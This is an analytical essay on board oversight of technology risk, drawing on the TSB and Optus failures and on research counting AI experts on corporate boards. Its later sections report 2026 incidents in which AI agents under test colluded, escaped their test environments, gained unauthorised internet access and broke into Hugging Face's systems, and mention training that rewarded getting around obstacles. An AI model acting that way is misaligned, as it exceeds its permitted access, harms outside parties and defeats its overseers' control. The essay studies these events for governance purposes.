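TSB's systems failed after an IT migration, not a cyberattack. The bank had rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, built a new platform, and TSB moved most of its operations to it over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online banking, the mobile app, telephone banking and branch systems failed. TSB had 5.2 million customers and received 225,492 complaints, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's notice, *TSB Bank plc* (2022). TSB's two regulators fined it a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

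The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) reports that TSB's new platform had two data centres meant to share the work, so that if one failed the other could carry on. TSB had planned to test them running together, but in the weeks before the migration SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB's IT staff agreed informally. They kept no record of the decision and did not pass it up to any committee, because they saw it as purely technical. After the migration, errors in how the two centres worked together cut off customers using the website and the app.

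In the interview study, security chiefs worried about colleagues who deliberately filter bad news. TSB's IT staff did not think they had any bad news, so they would probably have given directors the same reassurance in a private meeting. To hear anything different, a director would have had to ask specifically about the test.

There were three board meetings at which a technically trained director could have intervened:

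| Date | What the board approved | What a trained director could have asked | Was an answer available? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 October 2017 | A new plan, after TSB had postponed the migration | What technical faults caused the delays, and how long will each take to fix? | Only in part, because TSB had not investigated the causes adequately |
| 10 April 2018 | A formal notice to Lloyds that committed TSB to migrating | Have we tested both data centres running together? | Probably, from the IT staff |
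| 18 April 2018 | A sub-committee with the power to start the migration | Which of the suppliers' assurances describe finished work? | Yes, in the suppliers' own letters |

October was probably the best opportunity, because the board could still have changed the timetable without reversing a commitment to Lloyds. The new plan set 15 March 2018 as the earliest migration date, a little over four months after the original one. Almost a month before the board approved the plan, TSB had told the public to expect the migration in the first quarter of 2018. Any director could have asked why four months would be enough. An expert might have noticed that managers had chosen the date first and fitted the work to it, and could have asked for an estimate based on the work.

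By 18 April the directors faced a 972-page memo, which would take more than 32 hours to read at two minutes a page. In it, each part of the bank stated that it was ready, and the risk and internal audit teams gave their opinions. Some of those teams' earlier reviews had been narrow or valid only for the day they were done, but nobody seems to have told the board this. The final report on testing arrived the afternoon before the meeting. It noted that the tests of digital services had not used both data centres together, but did not describe this as a risk.

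An expert who asked about the data centres would have improved TSB's chances but would not have made the migration safe. The regulator says only that a full test might have revealed some of the faults. The platform also had capacity and coding problems, and SABIS had not properly rehearsed its response to a serious failure.

The list of risks was another warning that any director could have noticed. TSB had identified 22 risks to the programme by December 2016, and the list never changed. It did not explicitly include the risk that SABIS would fail to deliver, although SABIS had never managed a large group of British subcontractors. Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* gives the number of suppliers as 85.

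### Missing challenge or missing expertise?

TSB's board commissioned its own inquiry from the law firm Slaughter and May, which faulted the directors for not challenging managers enough. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the directors had asked "a number of pertinent questions" but had missed some "common sense challenges". This suggests that the questions they missed did not require a background in IT. *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown* (Williams, 2019) reports that TSB's chairman, Richard Meddings, said the board disagreed with some of the findings.

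The Prudential Regulation Authority put more weight on missing information. It concluded that the timetable, the departures from the testing plan and SABIS's readiness do not appear to have been "sufficiently discussed" with the board. The wording may be cautious partly because TSB settled the case in return for a 30 percent discount on the fine. In its notice, the regulator assumed that a board may lack specialist knowledge, and gave the technical executive responsibility for recognising that a decision carries risk and explaining that risk to the directors. It also warned banks against concentrating expertise in one person, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on a lone expert director.

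At TSB, that executive was the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 (*Final Notice*, 2023). According to Freshfields' summary of the case, he had not considered carefully enough whether to investigate further before assuring the board about the migration. The board therefore had access to technical expertise, but from an executive whose own project was under review. A director who had run a bank migration elsewhere could have checked his assurance more independently. This makes TSB a stronger case than Equifax for having an expert on the board, although neither inquiry's main criticism was that the board lacked one.

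### Emergency calls at Optus

On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus blocked calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, for almost 14 hours in parts of the country. About three-quarters of the 605 attempted calls failed. An independent review by Kerry Schott, commissioned by Optus, linked two deaths to the outage. Engineers made the critical mistakes during the upgrade, a routine task that no board would expect to approve.

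Optus gave its contractor, Nokia, the wrong instructions, and Nokia then chose a method that shut down equipment without redirecting calls (RNZ, 2025). Ordinary calls still connected by another route, but emergency calls did not. Ground News' *Australia's Optus September Outage Review Flags Urgent Protocol Gaps* reports that five callers told Optus's call centre they could not get through, but the call centre did not pass the warnings on.

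Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports that Schott counted at least ten mistakes and found gaps in "process, accountability and escalation protocols". ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* adds that Optus had lost effective control of network operations it had outsourced. These findings concern how people did and supervised the work. They do not show whether directors knew too little about networks, so the case is weaker evidence about board expertise than TSB's.

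Schott's finding most relevant to the board was that risk management was deficient in all "three lines of defence". In this common model, operating staff manage their own risks, a separate risk team checks them, and internal auditors check both. Directors get much of their information about risk from these groups, so Optus's directors were probably poorly informed. Adopting the model does not guarantee good information. TSB already used it in 2018, and Equifax began introducing it after its breach.

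The outage was over in 14 hours, too quickly for a board meeting to help, so the board's realistic opportunity came earlier. Optus had suffered another major outage in November 2023, and the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the review that followed, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Review into the Optus outage of 8 November 2023*. By January 2025, almost eight months before the firewall upgrade, the government had also responded to a Senate report on that outage. At any meeting in those months, a director could have asked where emergency calls go when engineers switch off part of the network and how quickly Optus would notice if those calls were failing, and the best answer would have been the result of a live test.

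After the 2023 outage, even a director without technical training had good reason to ask whether emergency calls were safe. Relevant training would have helped the director judge the answer. A career security chief may know a lot about firewalls but very little about how a phone network routes emergency calls, so a company that recruits one technology expert has to guess which kind of failure it will face.

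Optus's chairman, John Arthur, announced that the consulting firm Kearney would oversee and verify improvements to the mobile network, as the board had agreed with the communications minister (Optus, 2025). Equifax's experience shows a weakness in Proudfoot and Madnick's advice to get technical knowledge from consultants, because the company paid for good advice and did not act on it in time. Deloitte had criticised Equifax's patching before the breach, and in March 2017 the security firm Mandiant, which was investigating an earlier theft of tax documents, warned that unpatched systems could be a sign of major problems.

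Arthur later said that Optus would impose financial penalties on staff it held accountable and dismiss them "in appropriate cases", as Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports. Optus also agreed to carry out all 21 of Schott's recommendations, according to The Daily Aus' *Optus to adopt all recommendations from independent review*.

### Failures without a comparison group

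A question that would have exposed a fault is easy to find once the fault is known. Anyone reading TSB's memo today knows to look for the data centres. The directors had 972 pages on what might go wrong, and an expert among them could have spent the meeting on security or data quality, neither of which caused the main disruption.

Even a director who asks the right question may not change the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert on TSB's board had a 60 percent chance of asking about the data centres and an 80 percent chance of getting a correct answer. Suppose also that a correct answer had a 50 percent chance of leading the board to postpone the migration, and that a delay had a 70 percent chance of preventing the worst of the disruption. Multiplying these gives the expert about a 17 percent chance of changing the outcome. For another director with a 20 percent chance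 of asking, the figure would be about 6 percent. The expert would be worth having, but the migration would still usually have failed.

Inquiries also have no comparison group. If 80 percent of all boards never ask searching questions about technology, and asking them makes no difference, then three failed companies picked at random would all have such boards about half the time (0.8³ = 51 percent). The warnings about Equifax have the same problem. MSCI had given the company its lowest overall rating, which also covers environmental and social matters. About 5 percent of companies received that rating, and very few of them can have had a breach as large as Equifax's. A director who treated each such rating as an emergency would have raised many false alarms.

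No one holds an inquiry into a disaster that a board prevented. TSB may have prevented a worse failure than the one it had in April 2018. In September 2017, the bank decided not to migrate that November, when the platform was even less ready. If the April migration had gone well, few people outside the bank would have heard about that decision.

Researchers could reduce both problems by collecting board papers from failed and successful migrations, removing anything that reveals the outcome, and asking experienced IT executives and other directors which migrations they would have postponed. If the executives postponed more of the failures than the other directors did, but no more of the successes, that would suggest that their expertise helps. The main difficulty would be finding enough cases. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, TSB was the first major British bank to attempt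 a migration of that scale and complexity, so most of the comparisons would have to come from smaller projects or other countries.

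## What the findings imply for directors overseeing machine learning

No published study appears to show whether AI experts on boards make AI failures rarer. Machine-learning systems, which find patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, can fail by stating falsehoods, treating groups of people unfairly or doing things their makers did not intend. In 2025 and 2026 researchers counted the AI experts on boards and compared AI incidents with companies' disclosures, but nobody seems to have studied the experts and the incidents together. Anyone who recommends an AI expert for a board therefore has to argue from the research on cyber and IT failures.

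### The nearest evidence

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. When an incident involved an SEC-registered company, they compared it with the risks the company described in its filings. They had filings from both before and after the incident in 1,901 cases. In half of these, the company never disclosed a risk of that type. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent.

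The study has no data on directors, but its dataset is public, so another researcher could add that information. The share of incidents whose risk the company had not disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, while a growing number of boards claimed AI experience. These trends would be correlated even if directors had no influence on disclosure, so the researcher would have to compare companies within the same year.

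*Enhancing AI Governance*, a paper by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood from the research firm MSCI, examines the position of AI experts on corporate boards. Among 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries, the share with an AI expert on the board rose from 15 percent in December 2021 to 25 percent in June 2025. Only 14 percent had what the paper calls an integrated expert, an AI expert who is also independent, has or expects to get a financial stake in the company, sits on fewer than four boards, and holds a committee seat or other formal role. AI experts most often failed the requirement to hold a formal role.

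These criteria describe a director's position, not what the director does, so an integrated expert may never ask about AI. US companies lead with 25 percent, perhaps partly because they commonly require directors to own shares. Tufford and colleagues did not measure any harm in their own paper. They cite a study that found less misconduct at companies whose lead independent director met similar criteria, but that study covered misconduct in general.

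### Counts of AI experts

The newest figures for the S&P 500 come from the accounting firm EY. Its *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) counts the companies that cite AI experience for at least one director. The Conference Board, a business research group, counted individual directors (PR Newswire, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 2026). Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) quotes a lower figure for companies from a report it does not name.

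| Source | Population | What qualifies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Henderson and Smith | S&P 500, 2026 | Company cites AI experience in its proxy statement | 37% of companies; 5% of directors |
| Unnamed report, in Axios | S&P 500 | AI-related expertise | 13% of companies |
| Conference Board, in PR Newswire | S&P 500, 2025 | Company discloses AI expertise | 2.7% of directors |
| Tufford and colleagues | 1,120 companies in developed markets, 2021–2025 | Relevant work or academic experience in a biography | 25% of boards by 2025; 2% of directors |

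The 37 percent figure is up from 11 percent in 2022. But "AI experience" can mean very little. In EY's 2025 count, it ranged from leading a company pursuing growth through AI to holding a certificate in AI ethics (Corporate Compliance Insights, 2025). Almost any chief executive may soon qualify by leading such a company.

Companies may also be relabelling directors they already have. In a New Zealand poll, the share of boards with a dedicated AI expert jumped from 5 to 25 percent in a year. Institute of Directors New Zealand's *AI expertise on boards* points out that boards do not have enough vacancies to explain that. The US rise is slower, from 1 to 5 percent of directors, or about 200 people, and could come from new appointments. S&P 500 companies appointed 364 new independent directors in 2026, or 7 percent of the total, according to Morrison (2026), in *S&P 500 Board Composition*. That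 was the lowest number since 2016, so there were at least 1,450 appointments over four years, and the 200 would be at most one in seven of them. However, boards were putting more weight on chief executive and financial experience in that period, so some relabelling is likely.

AI committees are even rarer. Axios cites an NACD report that found 6 percent of boards had one, and ISS Governance's *Mind the Governance Gap* found that only 245 of 3,048 US companies disclosed any board oversight of AI.

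### Cybersecurity and machine learning compared

Researchers who study breaches can use legal disclosures, security ratings and audits, but much less of this evidence exists for machine learning. The closest thing to an outside rating of AI developers is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 developers' published safety policies. It rated what the companies had promised, whereas Bitsight rates security it can observe.

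| | Cybersecurity | Machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of an incident | Fairly settled for data breaches | Differs between databases |
| Reporting duties | SEC filing within four business days of finding an incident material; state notification laws | No AI-specific SEC rule; EU law sends reports of serious incidents to authorities, not the public |
| Outside ratings | Thousands of companies | Safety policies of a few developers |
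| Standards | Established catalogues of controls | Newer and less tested; leading developers write their own policies |
| Intelligent attackers | In hacks, but not in most outages | Sometimes a person misuses a model; often there is no attacker |
| Speed of change | Experts' knowledge dates within a few years | A company may release several new models in one year |
| Supply of experts | 1.9% of S&P 500 directors in WSJ Pro's 2022 count | 2% of directors in Tufford and colleagues' sample |

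Cybersecurity and AI experts each make up about 2 percent of directors in counts that require work in the field or, for AI, academic experience. By the Conference Board's count of disclosures, 27 percent of S&P 500 directors have cybersecurity expertise and 2.7 percent have AI expertise. The cybersecurity figure is probably so high because companies began to describe that expertise more generously once investors asked for it, and they may do the same with AI expertise.

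AI risk disclosures may already be growing less informative, as cyber risk disclosures did. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which companies' warnings about cyber risk were associated with later breaches, until SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to issue such warnings regardless of their exposure. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclose AI as a risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 83 percent in 2025. When nearly every company gives the warning, it no longer helps researchers tell which ones are in danger.

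### What each cyber finding depends on

Uneven detection and the tendency of attractive targets to appoint experts complicate the breach studies, and both problems are worse for AI incidents. The databases rely on news coverage, so they will record a famous company's chatbot error but may miss an unknown insurer's faulty claims model. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76 percent of the 1,901 incidents, or an average of about 27 a year each. The other 323 companies whose filings Allmendinger and colleagues collected averaged one each every seven or eight years. These five are also among the companies most likely to have directors who know AI, so a simple comparison would make it look as if such directors greatly increase the number of incidents.

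Xu and colleagues report a preliminary finding that companies with technology committees detect breaches sooner. Such detection depends on a definite event and a record of it. Developers often have both, because they keep transcripts of what their models did. A bank whose model rejects too many loan applicants from one neighbourhood may have neither. The failure is a pattern across many rejections, and the applicants do not know how the model treated other people. The bank will find the problem only if someone has ordered a comparison of approval rates, which a director who knows the field could request.

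Oversight becomes symbolic when directors lack the expertise to judge an executive's answers and that executive also sets the standard. Boards seem to lack this expertise in AI. In a McKinsey survey that Axios cites, 66 percent of directors said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with it. Executives also set the standard at any AI developer where managers write the safety policy that the board uses to judge them. But the expert directors in the interview study were useful because they knew what a good security programme looked like. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what makes an AI developer safe, so an expert may recognise a weak answer without being able to say what a good one would be.

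The companies that Benaroch and Chernobai followed added IT experience to their boards after a failure had lowered their share price. Companies do not seem to wait for a failure before appointing AI experts. These appointments multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, although only about 145 companies had any incident that Allmendinger and colleagues could match with filings. The kind of reverse causation in which failures lead to appointments is therefore less of a worry. However, a company is likely to appoint an AI expert when it is adopting more AI, which gives it more systems that can fail. The reported link between AI-savvy boards and profits gives companies another reason to do both at once.

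Ashraf and colleagues' result for audit committees is the hardest to apply to machine learning, because it depended on yearly audits of financial controls. No comparable audit covers companies' machine-learning systems.

### Companies that use other companies' models

Most boards oversee machine learning that their company has bought. A retailer may rent a chatbot for customer service, and a hospital may license software that reads scans. Many of the risks resemble those of depending on any outside supplier, as TSB did on SABIS and Optus did on Nokia. The supplier can change the model without telling the customer, and the customer's staff may not know how to check its output or keep working without the model.

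A director with a background in IT could ask which decisions depend on the model, what the contract requires when the supplier changes it, and when staff last worked without it. Asking these questions doesn't require knowing how to train a neural network. The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026) is sceptical that every board needs a dedicated AI expert, and that scepticism seems right for companies of this kind.

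Companies that only use AI seem to overlook the risk more often than developers do. Companies that provided the AI system had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58 percent of incidents, compared with 24 percent for companies that only used it. Part of that gap comes from Tesla, which supplies driver-assistance software to private drivers and had disclosed the risk in 93 percent of its incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies using AI rely on general warnings about defective products.

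Some AI failures are also less obvious than an outage. Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, advises boards to set written thresholds for when staff must report an AI failure upwards, so that ambiguous ones are not missed. For example, a retailer could require staff to tell the audit committee about any wrong answer its chatbot gives to more than 100 customers. A director can insist on such a rule without understanding the model, though an expert might choose a better threshold.

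### Warnings before the 2026 incidents

Developers face an additional risk because a model can do damage during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. AI agents, which are models working through a task on their own, escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a scientist from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their remit did not cover earlier incidents, OpenAI's own response, or what the company's directors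 knew.

OpenAI's technical report shows what its staff knew. Agents in training began leaving one another messages in mid-May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a security test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and it shut the service down. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the new escape began the next day. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the breach on 20 July.

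If the board's safety committee met four times a year at even intervals, the chance that it met between 26 May and 8 July was 47 percent. A director who asked at that meeting whether any model had got out of its test environment might still have been told that none had. As at TSB, the people briefing the board could have sincerely believed their wrong answer. According to OpenAI, even in early July the importance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

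A standing rule would have been more likely to work than a well-timed question. The board could have required staff to pause a test whenever a model reached the internet without permission, and to get a named executive's approval before resuming. A former security chief would know that an on-call engineer under pressure tends to keep things running. A director with a machine-learning background might have asked whether training was rewarding models for getting around obstacles. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training did reward this in some cases.

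California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that company officials told the state OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The attorney general calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the case concerns a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If the number is right and most of these incidents came before July, a director who had asked for a count would have received a clear warning.

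Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, another developer, disclosed three incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. In all four, a model under test gained access to real outside systems. The instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The fourth incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months, roughly as long as the average data breach in the IBM survey.

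The same outside partner had built all four tests. A director could have asked whether anyone at Anthropic had checked that the partner's machines were cut off from the internet, which is an ordinary question about a supplier. The models' behaviour was harder to foresee. Anthropic had described milder forms of it in its published reports on its models, but writes that its tests before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions.

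Anthropic also changed its explanation, from considering the incidents closer to operational failures in July to judging in September that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Directors briefed in July would have received a milder account even though nobody was filtering the information. The September assessment and its follow-up tests covered six models, including some released after the incidents. If a board meets quarterly, the model it discusses at one meeting could easily no longer be the newest by the next.

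### Technical directors at AI developers

OpenAI already had a board committee for this kind of risk. Its safety policy lets the Safety and Security Committee review decisions and demand reports, and lets the board reverse a decision. For this, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 90 percent for board-level risk oversight, tied with the South Korean company Naver for the highest score. Anthropic got 25 percent because its board approves the safety policy and receives reports on the models but has no designated risk committee. Nine of the 12 developers scored 10 percent or less.

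The committee also had relevant expertise, at least when OpenAI announced its membership in September 2024. Its chair, Zico Kolter, led the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and its members included Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. Anthropic's most prominent technical director is Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who is also the chief executive, so his knowledge does not make the board more independent of management.

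The committee's high score and its members' knowledge did not prevent the July incident. Equifax followed the same pattern, and both cases have the same limits as evidence. There appears to be no public record of what the committee had heard about the warnings in May and June. Directors' power to demand reports helps only if they know there is something to ask about.

After the incident, OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee would oversee the company's review. SecurityBrief US reports that management also briefs the committee regularly on the new controls. The committee is therefore supervising an inquiry into a failure that happened under its own oversight. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes an alternative in which outside researchers could run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. A board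 could commission such an investigation without an expert director, but an expert director would be better able to tell whether the investigators had enough access.

### The case for borrowing from cybersecurity, and against

Supporters of AI-expert directors can argue that experts in the interview study were useful because of habits, such as asking for an independent review, that had little to do with computer security. Those habits should work on any technical subject where managers know far more than the board. The 2026 incidents also involved mistakes that a career security chief would recognise, including an alert that staff did not act on, a poorly isolated test environment, and a supplier whose set-up nobody had verified. On this view, much of the evidence on cyber risk applies directly to AI developers, because a large part of their AI risk is cyber risk.

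A sceptic would reply that the cyber research has not established that expert directors reduce breaches, and that their effect on AI failures, where the data are worse, can be no more certain. A data breach also usually costs the company money, partly because the law forces it to notify customers, so a director who warns of breaches is protecting shareholders too, whereas many AI harms cost the company nothing. Filings covered the relevant type of risk in 67 percent of incidents where a system made errors, broke down or came under attack, but in only 2 percent of those involving disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem or concentration of power. An expert might recognise such harms and still find that the board has little reason to act.

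Appointing a specialist director may make oversight look better than it is. The law article *Specialist Directors* (2024) warns of "board washing", where a director's credentials hide how the company really behaves, and of other directors deferring too readily to the specialist. Both dangers seem greater with AI, because investors want to see AI experience but have no agreed way to check it.

The argument that these findings apply to machine learning is convincing for failures of security, suppliers and escalation, because directors can ask the same questions and check the answers. It is much weaker for unfair decisions or unexpected behaviour by a model, because even the people closest to the system may not know the answers. This suggests that a developer's board needs a security chief at least as much as a machine-learning researcher, although no study has compared the two kinds of director.

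### How many company-years a test would need

Suppose that 1 percent of companies have a serious AI incident each year, and that an AI expert on the board halves the rate to 0.5 percent. With equal numbers of company-years with and without an expert, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance requires, in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995] / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

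The total is about 9,400 company-years, in which researchers would expect roughly 47 incidents at companies without an expert and 23 at companies with one. If 37 percent of S&P 500 companies have an expert, as in Henderson and Smith's count, researchers would need to follow the whole index for about 18 years. By then, the models and the meaning of "AI expert" would have changed several times.

The required sample is probably larger. If serious incidents are as concentrated as the recorded ones, five companies would account for about three-quarters of them, and the result would depend mostly on who sat on those five boards. Excluding those companies would leave a yearly rate of about 0.24 percent, and each group would then need nearly 20,000 company-years of data.

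If only half of all incidents become public, the original sample requirement doubles to about 9,400 company-years in each group. If experts halve the number of incidents but also ensure that all of them become public, while other companies still disclose only half, the recorded rates are identical and no sample is large enough to detect the experts' effect.

Developers could answer the question much sooner by counting smaller events, such as each time a model under test reaches the internet without permission. Suppose a developer recorded 40 of these in the year before an expert joined the board and 20 in the year after, with the same amount of testing and monitoring. A drop that large would be unlikely to happen by chance, so two years of counts at one company would be enough to show that something had changed. To find out whether the director caused the drop, researchers would need the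 same counts from developers that had not appointed an expert.
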